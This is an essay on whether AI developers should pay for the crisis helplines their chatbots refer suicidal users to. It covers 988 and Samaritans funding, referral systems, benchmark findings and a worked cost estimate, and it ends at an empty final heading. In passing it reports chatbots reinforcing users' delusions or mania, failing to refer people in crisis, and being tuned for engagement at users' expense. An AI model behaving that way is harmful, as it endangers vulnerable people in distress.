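# Should AI developers fund the human services their products send vulnerable users to?

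## What happens when a chatbot refers someone to a human service, and who pays?

When a user of a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude writes about suicide, self-harm or acute distress, the chatbot may give the contact details of a human service. This is usually a crisis line, where trained people respond by phone, text or chat. The companies that build chatbots do not run these lines. In the United States, taxpayers cover most of the cost of the national line, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. Samaritans, the best known line in Britain and Ireland, relies on donors and volunteers. Whether AI developers should help pay for such services is a new version of an old dispute. Governments and courts have already made cigarette makers, opioid suppliers and gambling companies pay for health programmes, though in some cases much of the money was spent on other things.

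NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates, from data OpenAI released in autumn 2025, that more than a million people discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT each week. The 988 Lifeline received a little over 8 million contacts in 2025, or about 155,000 a week, according to HHS's *SAMHSA Announces $231M Funding Opportunity to Administer 988 Lifeline* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, since ChatGPT has users all over the world and many who raise the subject are in no danger. Still, if even a small share of those users followed a referral, crisis lines would receive noticeably more contacts.

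### From the chat window to a counsellor

A referral begins with detection. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a detection system separate from the model shows a banner when a conversation touches on suicide, self-harm or emotional distress, and the model may also mention resources in its replies. ChatGPT shows a short message such as "Help is available". According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, the trigger can be something the user types or a web page open in Atlas, the company's browser. Anthropic would rather show a banner nobody needs than miss a person who could use it. A false alarm places little burden on the company, because the user can dismiss the banner, which then does not reappear for about two hours. If the user acts on the banner, someone outside the company has to provide the help.

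Chatbots often recognize a user's distress but fail to refer them to help, according to new research reported in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026). Moen's review of published tests, *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (2026), which appears on an app maker's website, cites one in which none of 29 mental-health chatbots met a full standard for crisis response. In another, a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in 4 of 14 test cases involving suicidal thoughts. If developers fix these failures, crisis lines will probably hear from more people.

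The product then has to give a number that works where the user is. Helplines close, change their hours or serve only one region, and few software companies want to keep track of them in every country. ThroughLine does this for them, maintaining a directory of more than 1,500 verified services in over 170 countries. A developer can connect its product to the directory through an API, which lets one program request data from another, and get back services that match the user's location. The developer can also embed a ready-made panel where the user picks a country and a topic and sees the options to call, text or chat. Anthropic and OpenAI use ThroughLine, and Google works with it and with 988 on the hotline panels in its search results.

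Several of the largest consumer products thus rely on listings from one supplier, ThroughLine. Its public site, Find A Helpline, ranks the services it recommends, so in a country with several helplines, the order of the list affects which charity gets the contact. ThroughLine's *Terms of Use* (2025) describe a licence between ThroughLine and the platform, with the helplines as outside services that the directory links to. A developer can obtain a dependable referral system without making an agreement with any of the helplines.

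After a referral, the user has to contact the service, and many do not. Uptake is the share of referred people who do. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists the hand-off to human care among the unsolved problems, partly because some users prefer to keep talking to the AI. The paper draws on a March 2026 workshop with AI companies and clinicians. ChatGPT can also alert a friend or relative, but NPR found that this works only for users who named that person in advance.

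Users who do call a crisis line have to explain their situation from the beginning, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI passes the conversation on. This protects the user's privacy, but it also means the counsellor does not know that a chatbot sent the caller unless the caller mentions it. The *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* from the Jed Foundation, a US charity for young people's mental health, asks companies to provide a "warm hand-off" to crisis services and to publish how often users connected to 988. Without such a count, nobody can say with much confidence what the referrals cost the services that receive them.

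When a user in the United States contacts 988, the network routes calls by the caller's approximate location, texts by area code and web chats by zip code, according to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report from GAO, the audit office of Congress. If no local counsellor answers a call within about two minutes, or a text or chat within about five, the contact moves to a national backup centre, whose staff know less about services near the caller. Counsellors answered about 90 percent of calls in September 2025, though individual states ranged from 57 to 100 percent. Callers waited little more than half a minute on average. The monthly average wait for texts varied between 44 seconds and more than 12 minutes over three years, because written conversations last longer and some states do not staff them around the clock. A person who has been typing to a chatbot may well prefer to keep typing,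 and so join the queue with the least spare capacity.

After the conversation, the counsellor may direct some people to a local clinic or a mobile crisis team, or call emergency services, and each of these has its own budget. In Georgia, a fund that paid only for answering the phone would leave out most of the spending. The state put $18.4 million into its crisis and access line for fiscal 2026, while its 988 system and the crisis services around it cost $273.1 million in all, according to Vibrant Emotional Health's *Report on State Appropriations for the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (2026).

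### Who pays for 988

The 988 Lifeline is a network of more than 200 independently owned and operated crisis centres. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a federal health agency, oversees it and pays a nonprofit administrator, Vibrant Emotional Health, to coordinate it. SAMHSA's *FY 2026 Cooperative Agreement for 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Administrator* lists the administrator's duties: running the phone, text and chat systems day and night, setting clinical standards, contracting with the backup centres, planning for surges, and keeping the response rate at or above 90 percent. The tender allowed up to $231.5 million a year for this work. In May 2026 the government awarded Vibrant $255 million (HHS, *SAMHSA Awards $255 Million to Administer 988 Lifeline*, 2026).

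That award is a little under half the size of the Lifeline's federal budget, which Congress set at $534.6 million for fiscal 2026 (American Foundation for Suicide Prevention [AFSP], 2026). Other federal money goes to the states, which use it to hire and train counsellors. *HHS awards $383.4M to strengthen behavioral healthcare* (Ruder, 2026) reported a round of grants in September that included a combined $252 million for 988, suicide prevention and mobile crisis services.

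State budgets supply the other large share. Vibrant Emotional Health estimates that legislatures appropriated about $535 million from general funds, not counting five states. The entries for individual states add up to roughly $522 million, but that sum includes the full amount of two-year budgets, such as Washington's $130 million and Ohio's $48.5 million. Spreading those budgets over two years brings the states' annual contribution closer to $390 million. Federal and state budgets together would then provide about $900 million a year, excluding the telephone fees that twelve states charge for 988 and some private gifts that nobody tracks publicly.

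Funding for 988 varies widely by state. New York pays $60 million a year from its general fund. Arkansas runs its system on $1.56 million, mainly from federal grants. Texas set up a trust fund for 988 in 2025 but put no money in it.

Demand keeps rising. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that contacts in March 2026 were 15 percent higher than a year earlier and nearly 50 percent higher than two years earlier. A survey in *JAMA Network Open* that reached 77 percent of the centres found that 71 percent were understaffed and 89 percent lacked the money to hire, according to The Washington Times (2026). Pay is only part of the problem. State officials told GAO that the work is stressful, that turnover is high, and that recruiting and training a replacement takes a long time. New funding from any source would therefore take time to increase the number of counsellors.

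### A line that runs on donations

Samaritans is funded quite differently. Volunteers answer its phones, and the charity counted more than 3.3 million calls for help across the UK and Ireland in the year covered by its *Impact Report 2024/25*. The central charity took in £27.5 million in the year to March 2025. Donations and legacies made up £18.8 million of it, and government grants and contracts about £2 million, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history SAMARITANS*. These accounts leave out the local branches, most of which are separate charities, so the whole operation costs more than £27.5 million. They also leave out the largest contribution, the volunteers' unpaid hours.

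Income from donations and legacies fluctuates. It fell from £16.5 million in 2021 to £13.2 million in 2023 before recovering, and Samaritans' central charity has spent more than it received in each of the past four years. It is now closing around half of its 200 branches, despite protests from volunteers and several MPs. The chief executive defended the plan in Civil Society's *Samaritans bosses reject MPs' last-minute call to pause closures* (2026), arguing that some callers still could not get through, particularly at night. The charity's online chat, its service most like using a chatbot, was still a pilot in 2024, running six evenings a week with 700 volunteers.

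Samaritans also provides a small precedent for industry funding. According to Samaritans, six telecoms companies in Ireland cover the cost of calls to its helpline under a voluntary partnership, which they have extended for another five years. The companies pay for carrying the calls but not for answering them.

### The legal duty to refer

The law now requires some of these referrals. Moen notes that state laws require chatbot operators to have a crisis protocol. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, applies to companion chatbots, systems that can meet a user's social needs through human-like conversation. Operators must maintain and publish a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, which must include a notice referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, likewise requires operators to make reasonable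 efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service.

In both states the operator's duty ends with the notice. Neither law makes the operator pay the service that receives the user, or check whether anyone there is free to answer. New York puts the penalties it collects from violators towards suicide prevention, but an operator that obeys the law doesn't have to contribute anything to the crisis line. A state can therefore increase demand on a crisis line by regulating chatbot operators, and leave the line to seek the extra money from its usual funders.

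From July 2027, California will require chatbot operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year. That count could be many times the number of people who called. It will also be higher for a product with a sensitive detector than for one that misses most of its distressed users. If a legislature based a charge on this count, it would reward companies for showing fewer notices.

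### Terms for moving the money

A *levy* is a compulsory charge on the firms of one industry, spent on a stated purpose. Britain has charged gambling operators a levy since 2025 to pay for research, prevention and treatment. A *settlement fund* is money that a company pays to end a lawsuit, some or all of which goes to programmes that address the harm. The 1998 settlement between US states and the big cigarette makers paid for a national foundation against youth smoking. Lawyers in such cases often ask for *abatement*, a remedy that pays to reduce a continuing harm to the public. Abatement can fund addiction treatment for a county with an opioid epidemic, but it doesn't include compensation for a bereaved family.

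*Earmarking* means reserving revenue by law or contract for one purpose. Oklahoma did this in 2026, when a federal grant for its 988 line was about to run out. A budget deal moved $5.96 million into a separate account for the line, according to KGOU's *Lawmakers to continue funding Oklahoma's mental health hotline* (2026). *Supplantation* means using new earmarked money to replace existing public spending. If an AI levy paid $5.96 million into Oklahoma's account next year and the legislature took its own $5.96 million out, the entire levy would go to the hotline, but the hotline would have no more money than before.

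*Capture* is the paying industry's influence over what a funded body studies, says or does. For example, a crisis line might drop a study of callers harmed by chatbots because it fears losing a chatbot maker's grant. *Dependence* is a service's or government's reliance on the industry's payments, which gives it an interest in the industry's sales. A state that funded its hotline with a percentage of chatbot subscription revenue would lose hotline money whenever it persuaded people to cancel.

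## How much extra work do AI products create for human services?

Nobody has measured the extra work. OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show signs of being suicidal, and researchers have tested how often chatbots refer such users to a service. The extra work for crisis lines also depends on how many users contact one because of a referral, and how many talk to a chatbot when they would otherwise have called a crisis line. No company or crisis line appears to have published either number.

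The support burden an AI product creates consists of the harm it causes and the contacts it adds to human services, minus the contacts it prevents. Suppose a man who has been suicidal for months tells ChatGPT about it. At that point, the product has added nothing to anyone's workload. If it then encourages a delusion until he needs hospital treatment, it has harmed him. If it gives him the number of a crisis line and he rings, when he would otherwise have told nobody, it has added a contact. If the conversation calms him on a night when he would otherwise have rung, it has prevented one. The best-known statistic measures the distress that users bring with them, which is not part of the support burden.

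### Distress that users bring to the product

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company wrote detailed definitions of such conversations, asked outside clinicians to review them, and measured how often matching conversations occurred in its traffic. It also found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05 percent of messages.

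OpenAI warns that the estimate may change significantly as its methods improve. Rare events are hard to count because even a good detector produces many false alarms. Suppose 15 of every 10,000 users are planning suicide. A detector that catches 14 of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users would flag about 24 people, ten of them by mistake. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates with the estimate. Undercounting is just as likely, since the 0.15 percent leaves out users who only hint at what they are thinking.

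According to the same announcement, 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people twice.

OpenAI does not appear to have updated the 0.15 percent figure since. In August, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used it to estimate that 1.35 million people a week were affected, assuming ChatGPT had 900 million users. A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported more than one billion weekly users, which would raise the estimate to 1.5 million. That assumes the share has stayed the same as the user base has grown, and it excludes other chatbots.

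Many more people use chatbots for milder troubles. A study covered in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) found that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI turn to it for emotional support or other mental health help. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share is almost half. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 13 to 17 million such users among American adults. Most of them probably don't need a crisis line.

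### Why a weekly count does not give a yearly one

Multiplying 1.5 million by 52 gives 78 million person-weeks, which counts someone who writes to ChatGPT about suicide every week of the year 52 times. The number of people over the year could be anywhere from 1.5 million, if the same people came back each week, to 78 million, if every week brought entirely new people. OpenAI has not said how often the same users return.

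The figure of 78 million seems much too high, since it would be nearly 8 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that 12.8 million American adults, about 5 percent, seriously considered suicide in 2023, and not all of them would have discussed it with a chatbot. The comparison is rough, because more people use ChatGPT over a year than in any one week, and most of them do not live in the United States.

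Treating person-weeks as people would distort cost estimates because uptake rates usually measure the share of people who use a service. If 3 percent of referred people ring a crisis line at some point in the year, applying that rate to 78 million person-weeks would count the same person once for every week in which they were referred.

### How often chatbots refer

*DistressBench* (October 2026), by Rein, Oathout and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, also found the failures to refer that Nix reported. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, along with a checklist of what a good reply should do in each. The researchers tested 25 models on these conversations, and a panel of three AI judges marked the replies. In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it missed at least one checklist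 step for connecting the user to help. The rate ranged from 15.9 percent for the strongest model to 69.6 percent for the weakest.

Most of the incomplete conversations still included a referral, so these percentages do not mean that a third of users get none. The researchers examined 200 of these conversations and found that the model had named a crisis line or emergency service in 77 percent of them. Only 5.5 percent offered no route to human help at any point. More often, the advice was generic, or it appeared early in the conversation but not in the final reply. If the models that took every step also named a service, then models named one in roughly nine out of ten crises they fully recognized.

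The median model met 82.5 percent of the criteria for recognizing a crisis, but only 70.3 percent of those for connecting the user to help. Rein and colleagues queried the models directly, without the crisis banners that consumer products add, so users of those products may see a helpline number more often than the benchmark suggests. The conversations were also simulated, in English, and mostly three messages long.

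### How often people follow the referral

Researchers know much less about what users do after a chatbot gives them a service's number. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found no research on whether young people use the services that chatbots recommend. AI companies have data on how many users click on these referrals, but outside researchers cannot see it. Zuromski, Meagher and their two colleagues all work for Crisis Text Line, an American text service that chatbots may refer people to, so they have both expertise and an interest in the answer.

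The most direct evidence on adults comes from a survey by Ajmani and colleagues of 53 Americans who had used an AI chatbot during a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly suggested one. One respondent found the suggestions frustrating and went to sleep.

True uptake could still be above zero. If the chatbot had referred everyone in the survey and true uptake were 5 percent, a random group of 53 would contain no callers about one time in fifteen. The group was also not random. The researchers recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a charity, and 79 percent of respondents were satisfied with the AI conversation they described. Only four had turned to the chatbot while actively suicidal, and more than half had never tried a helpline.

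In the same survey, 20 percent of respondents sought professional care after talking to the chatbot, and 18 percent talked to a friend or relative. Some already had a therapist, and the survey can't show that the chatbot caused any of this. But if the pattern held more widely, clinics would see more of the chatbot's users than crisis lines would, and might take on more of the extra work.

Search engines have shown helpline notices for much longer than AI products have. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, analysed ten months of anonymous searches on Bing and Google in the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and Taiwan. People who saw a notice were no more or less likely to search for suicide again. The study tracked only searches, so it doesn't show how many people called a helpline.

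A chatbot company could report the use of its crisis banner better by adopting three measures from advertising. The trial report *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* describes them for a campaign aimed at people in crisis: how often the advertisement appeared, how many people clicked it, and how many then took the action the campaign was meant to encourage.

A chatbot can do more than a search page to persuade someone to call. Kaveladze and colleagues suggest that it could rehearse a crisis line call with the user. They argue that a templated referral can feel like a dismissal and discourage people from seeking help later. Several of them work or have worked for Microsoft, which sells a chatbot. If their suggestions worked, more people would call crisis lines, which would add to the lines' workload.

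### What helplines report

Several helplines say that chatbots are sending them callers. Better Internet for Kids' *Latest helpline trends quarter 4 2025*, which covers European helplines for problems children face online, reports that AI tools, particularly ChatGPT, had pointed many callers to a helpline. It adds that people who write in have often used AI to compose their messages. This may also increase contacts by making it easier to ask for help.

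Callers to TeleMANAS, India's national mental health line, increasingly speak to a chatbot before they call, according to South First's *Youngsters turn to AI for mental health* (2026). NAPAC, a British charity for adults abused as children, says some callers have told it that ChatGPT directed them to seek help. eWeek's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse* dates these calls to the past six to twelve months.

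No crisis line appears to publish how many callers chatbots send it, and rising totals don't show this. The Dutch suicide prevention line, 113 Zelfmoordpreventie (2026), received 236,000 requests for help in 2025, 27 percent more than the year before. According to Crisis Text Line's *Annual Trends*, more people in the United States texted the service in 2025 than in any earlier year. Chatbots may account for some of the growth, but publicity, hardship and greater willingness to ask for help may also contribute. Crisis Text Line mentions wildfires and mass layoffs.

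### Distress that the product causes or worsens

The evidence of harm comes mainly from individual cases and simulations. Families have sued AI companies, alleging that chatbots led relatives to suicide or supported them in it. ICT&health's *Generative AI and mental health* (2026) describes an analysis of 71 news articles about 36 cases of alleged harm. Such cases show that something can go badly wrong, but not how often it does. Journalists hear of only some cases, and a death that follows months of conversation with a chatbot might have happened without the chatbot.

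In August 2026 the evaluation group Transluce published a comparison of 77 versions of AI models, based on more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users in crisis. Older models such as GPT-4o reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82 percent of the relevant conversations. The newest did so in about 2 to 36 percent and more often helped users reach human support. Transluce designed many of its simulated users to be difficult cases, so multiplying these rates by OpenAI's 0.07 percent would not give the number of people harmed. The results suggest that the risk per conversation has fallen a good deal, but the number of users has grown.

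If a chatbot does make someone psychotic or manic, the work would go to emergency departments, psychiatric wards and the person's family, perhaps without anyone calling a crisis line. A count of calls would then miss what may be the most expensive part of the burden.

### Contacts that the chatbot prevents

Some users say chatbots have helped them through a crisis. Advocates most often cite a study of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which 30 said it had helped them avoid suicide. Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, use this finding to argue that lawsuits and regulation could drive companies to abandon a useful service. They also cite a survey in which more than 92 percent of young people who had taken mental health advice from a chatbot found the advice helpful.

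The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a randomized trial of Woebot, a chatbot built for mental health support. After two weeks, Woebot had moderately reduced symptoms of depression, by a little under half a standard deviation. A trial is stronger evidence than a survey, but Woebot is a specialised product, and the result may not apply to a general chatbot talking to someone who is suicidal.

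*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that 121 of 197 patients seeking psychotherapy at a German university clinic had used a chatbot in a personal crisis, and 82 of those 121 found it unhelpful. The contrast with the satisfied Americans surveyed by Ajmani and colleagues may come largely from who was asked, since people whom a chatbot had helped enough would be less likely to go to a psychotherapy clinic.

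All of these findings concern how people felt. A user who found a chatbot helpful may never have considered calling a crisis line, in which case the chatbot did not prevent a call. In the American survey, about a third of respondents said they had no professional or friend to turn to at the time, so for them the chatbot probably did not replace any other help.

Preventing a call is also not always good. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she hid from her therapist, parents and best friend, NPR reports. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it, and she died by suicide in February 2025. Her mother believes that the chatbot kept Sophie from confiding in other people. Zuromski and colleagues warn that young people who feel understood by a chatbot may put off seeking help while their symptoms get worse.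 A crisis line's accounts do not distinguish a person who recovers after talking to a chatbot from one who needed a counsellor and never called.

As models improve, they could raise or lower demand for human services. The median model in DistressBench met 46 percent of the criteria for calming a crisis, while the best met 74.6 percent. If other developers caught up on calming users, fewer people might need to call these services. Catching up on referrals could increase calls, because more people would have the number.

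### A worked estimate

The yearly cost of added contacts can be written as a product:

*weekly users × share in distress × yearly multiple × share referred × uptake × cost per contact*

The yearly multiple is the number of different users in distress over a year divided by the number in one week. With a multiple of 10, 1.5 million people a week means 15 million a year. The estimate below covers ChatGPT worldwide and assumes that each person who follows a referral contacts a service once.

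Only the number of users and the middle value for distress come from OpenAI; the rest are assumptions. The share referred is based loosely on DistressBench. The cost per contact comes from dividing roughly $900 million in public budgets for 988 by some 8 million contacts a year, which gives an average of a little over $110. An additional call might cost much less than that on a quiet night, or more if the line has to hire. Costs would also be lower in many other countries.

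| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Yearly cost if only this changes from the middle case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | no change |
| Share in distress | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.25% | $24 million to $60 million |
| Yearly multiple | 4 | 10 | 20 | $14 million to $72 million |
| Share referred | 60% | 80% | 95% | $27 million to $43 million |
| Uptake | 0.5% | 3% | 10% | $6 million to $120 million |
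| Cost per contact | $50 | $100 | $200 | $18 million to $72 million |
| **Contacts a year** | **12,000** | **360,000** | **4.75 million** | |
| **Cost a year** | **$0.6 million** | **$36 million** | **$950 million** | |

The high estimate is nearly 1,600 times the low one. Both extremes are unlikely, since every assumption would have to err in the same direction. Uptake affects the result most, by a factor of 20, because there is so little evidence to narrow it. The yearly multiple has the next largest effect, and OpenAI could calculate it from its own records.

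If 15 percent of users lived in the United States, the American share of the cost would be about $5 million under the middle estimate, well under 1 percent of what federal and state budgets provide for 988. Under the high estimate, it would be about $140 million, or around 16 percent of that funding. Under the middle estimate, chatbot referrals would be a minor expense for the American crisis system as a whole, but they could still be a serious problem for an understaffed text service at night.

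Treatment after the call could cost more than the call. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* cites a study of 376 callers to the American lifeline, in which 44 percent of the suicidal or crisis callers whom counsellors referred to mental health care used it. If counsellors referred half of the 360,000 people in the middle case, about 79,000 would receive care at that rate. If treatment cost $1,000 per person, the total would be $79 million, more than twice the cost of answering all 360,000. Some would already have been in treatment, so not all of that would be new spending.

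The table also leaves out contacts that chatbots prevent. In the middle case, 15 million people in distress produce 360,000 contacts. If 2.4 percent of those 15 million would have contacted a crisis line but didn't because they talked to the chatbot, the two effects would cancel out. The break-even point is lower if some of the referred callers would have found the number without the chatbot. On present evidence, chatbots could be adding to crisis lines' work or reducing it.

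### Data that would settle the net effect

Crisis lines could start with a short survey after the conversation that asks people how they found the service and includes chatbots as an answer. It would be just as useful to ask whether they would have got in touch without the chatbot. Otherwise, crisis lines would attribute to chatbots some contacts they would have received anyway.

Estimating the extra work would require AI companies to publish how many different users they flag each month and each year, their detectors' error rates, and how many users see a referral and then tap to call, text or chat. California's reporting rule will supply only the number of notices. A user who taps may still hang up or give up waiting before a conversation starts, so the companies and crisis lines would also have to compare their totals.

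A staggered launch would be the clearest test of how many contacts an AI product adds. A company could introduce a more prominent call button in some American states a few months before the others, while users in every state kept the existing referral. If contacts to 988 rose faster in the early states, the difference would be a fair estimate of how many the button added.

Contacts that chatbots prevent are harder to measure because they leave no record at the crisis line. Zuromski and colleagues propose following young people at high risk over time and asking them several times a day about their mood, their suicidal thoughts and whom they have turned to, including chatbots. Such a study could show whether people who talk to a chatbot on a bad night are less likely to contact a human service in the following days, or take longer to do so. It would have to account for how bad each night was,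 because people may be more likely to turn to both chatbots and human services on their worst nights.

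## Does referring people to a service create a duty to pay for it?

A referral on its own is a weak reason to charge a company. Friends, schools and search engines all send people to crisis lines without being charged for it. The better arguments for payment rest on more than the referral, such as harm that the product caused or a law that made the referral compulsory. They depend on different claims about causation, some of which are much easier to support than others.

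### Who has proposed payment

Few people have asked AI companies to fund crisis lines. Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who runs the suicide prevention nonprofit Now Matters Now, did so in an interview, *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025). She said that since chatbot companies are "pulling in enormous funding", they should invest part of it in services like 988, so that people are ready to take over directly from the chatbot. She did not name an amount or say whether companies should be legally required to pay.

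In Britain, similar proposals have concerned social media. Simon Stevens, then head of NHS England, wanted companies such as Facebook and Twitter to help pay for treating the mental health problems he blamed on them, according to PoliticsHome's *NHS chief calls for levy on social media firms*. *Regulate big tech like the banks to protect children* sets out a "polluter pays" plan from the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity. The plan would extend the levy that funds Ofcom, the communications regulator, and spend the extra money on research into online harm, not on helplines.

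An Illinois bill came closer than New York's law to funding a crisis line. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Model Safety Act* (2026) would fine operators of companion chatbots up to $15,000 a day for breaking its rules and put the money into the state's 988 trust fund, which pays for call centres and mobile crisis teams. The state senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee in May, according to FastDemocracy's *AI Companion Model Safety Act* (2026). Fines under New York's law go to a fund for mental health initiatives, education and awareness, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, so they may never pay for a counsellor.

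The organisations that might receive the money have mostly asked for other things. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots* (2026) calls on the British government to regulate chatbots and shorten the waits for NHS care that lead people to use chatbots. The Jed Foundation wants AI companies to hand users over to crisis services, but asks lawmakers to fund helplines. A bill in Congress would also use public money, authorizing $8 million for research and outreach on chatbots and young people's mental health, according to the *Addictive Design Act Section by Section* from Rep. Balint's office.

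### Making the polluter pay

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) for taxing activities that harm people outside the transaction. If the tax equals the harm, a company has to treat the harm as one of its own costs.

A hypothetical companion app earns $10 a month from each user and costs $6 per user to run, leaving a $4 profit. On average, each user needs $7 of extra hospital and crisis care because of the app. If the app is worth to users exactly what they pay, society as a whole loses $3 per user. The company could add safeguards for $2 per user that would cut the harm to $1, but its profit would fall to $2, so it has no financial reason to add them. With a tax equal to the harm, the original app would lose $3 per user and the safer one would make $1.

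A tax would require the product to cause extra harm on average, but nobody would have to establish which users it harmed. Individual cases are hard to judge. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* points out that about half of people who die by suicide had told a doctor within the previous month or so that they did not intend it. If clinicians often can't tell who is in danger, a court will struggle to determine whether a particular conversation led to a death. A tax could be based on comparing groups, such as whether users of a safer model need less hospital care than users of an older one.

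However, the average is unknown. As the previous section showed, chatbots may be adding to the work of human services or reducing it. If they reduce it overall, Pigou's reasoning would support a subsidy.

Pigou's tax also changes the company's behaviour however the government spends the revenue. The polluter argument can therefore justify charging AI companies, but giving the proceeds to crisis lines requires a further reason, such as evidence that they bear much of the cost.

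### Profiting from vulnerable users

Some critics object more to how AI companies make money than to the cost for services. Frances accuses OpenAI of making engagement nearly its only priority, and argues that a safer ChatGPT would be less attractive to users and much less profitable. Whiteside adds that longer conversations give companies more free data. If they are right, the features that put suicidal people at risk also make money for the companies.

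A company can profit from people in trouble without having a duty to fund services for them. Pharmacies make money from the sick and divorce lawyers from people ending their marriages, and neither has to fund a crisis line. Profit would support a duty to pay only if the company earned more from distressed users because they were distressed, and in a way that left them worse off.

There is little public evidence on how much AI developers earn from vulnerable users. Someone who talks to a chatbot all night on a free account uses computing power and pays no subscription. But emotional support is a growing part of what people use these products for. RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that about a fifth of young people were asking chatbots for mental health advice, up from about an eighth a year earlier. A company could help settle the question by comparing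 what it earns from users its detector flags as vulnerable with what it earns from everyone else.

### Charging whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, whether or not they did anything wrong. Suppose a developer could prevent $5 million of harm by spending $1 million on its model, while parents and schools would have to spend $3 million to prevent the same harm. If the developer has to pay for the harm, it will spend the $1 million to prevent it.

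This argument requires that the developer's choices change the amount of harm, which is easier to show than how much harm there is in total. In Transluce's simulations, older models reinforced delusions or mania far more often than the newest ones did. Only the developer can retrain the model, and users in the middle of a delusion are badly placed to protect themselves.

Calabresi's reasoning covers only the harm that a developer can prevent. In a Mental Health UK survey, *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, 24 percent of those who had used a chatbot for support gave long waits for mental health care as a reason. OpenAI cannot shorten an NHS waiting list, so by the same reasoning the government should bear the cost of that delay.

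Competition may also stop a company from making changes that look cheap. Bernstein (2026) argues in *From Bans to Recalls* that a company that made its companion bot safer would lose users to more engaging rivals. A charge on the harm each company causes would reduce the rivals' advantage. Bernstein prefers a recall regime, which would take unsafe bots off the market, setting a minimum standard for every company. Regulators could order a recall without putting a price on the harm, but a recall would raise no money for services.

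### Referrals that the law requires

Nearly a dozen states now require operators of companion chatbots to detect suicidal users and connect them to crisis resources, according to Hanson's *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. If these laws send crisis lines more callers without more money, the lines have a reasonable complaint, even if the chatbots harmed no one, as long as the referrals produce calls that would not otherwise have come.

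The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered *AB 1988* (2026) in April. The bill would require a companion chatbot to display 988's contact details when a user expresses an intent to harm themselves or others. After a second such statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a person working for the operator had reviewed the conversation. The operator would pay for this reviewer but not for 988's counsellors. The bill carries the label "Fiscal: No", which California uses for bills that need no review of their cost to the state.

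The bill's sponsor, Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, runs the largest 988 centre in California. The centre handled more than 246,000 contacts in 2025, about 43,000 more than the year before, according to LAist's *With demand up and funding down, California suicide and crisis centers struggle*. California's centres said they had too few counsellors, so 65 percent of crisis chats and texts went to other states. Gail Pellerin, who wrote the bill, led a request for $37 million more for the centres, but her bill would not have required chatbot operators to contribute.

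It is not obvious that AI developers should pay for the services they refer people to. The legislature created the extra work by requiring referrals, so a crisis line's claim for funding is first against the legislature. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025), New York lawmaker Alex Bores compared the referral duty with rules that require some people to report signs of danger. A teacher who has to report suspected child abuse does not pay for the investigation. The comparison supports making companies refer people, but it suggests that taxpayers should fund the help that follows.

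The phone fees for 988 are a better precedent for charging companies. Twelve states charge between 12 and 72 cents, The Washington Times reports. Many people reach the line by phone, and a phone bill is a convenient place to collect money. The fee doesn't depend on a claim that phones make people suicidal. Vibrant Emotional Health's *2025 988 fee model bill template* (2025) applies it to landlines, mobile phones and internet calling. A legislature could add chatbots on the ground that they have become another route to 988. It would not have to prove that chatbots harm anyone, though it should know roughly how many people reach 988 through them.

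### Objections to payment

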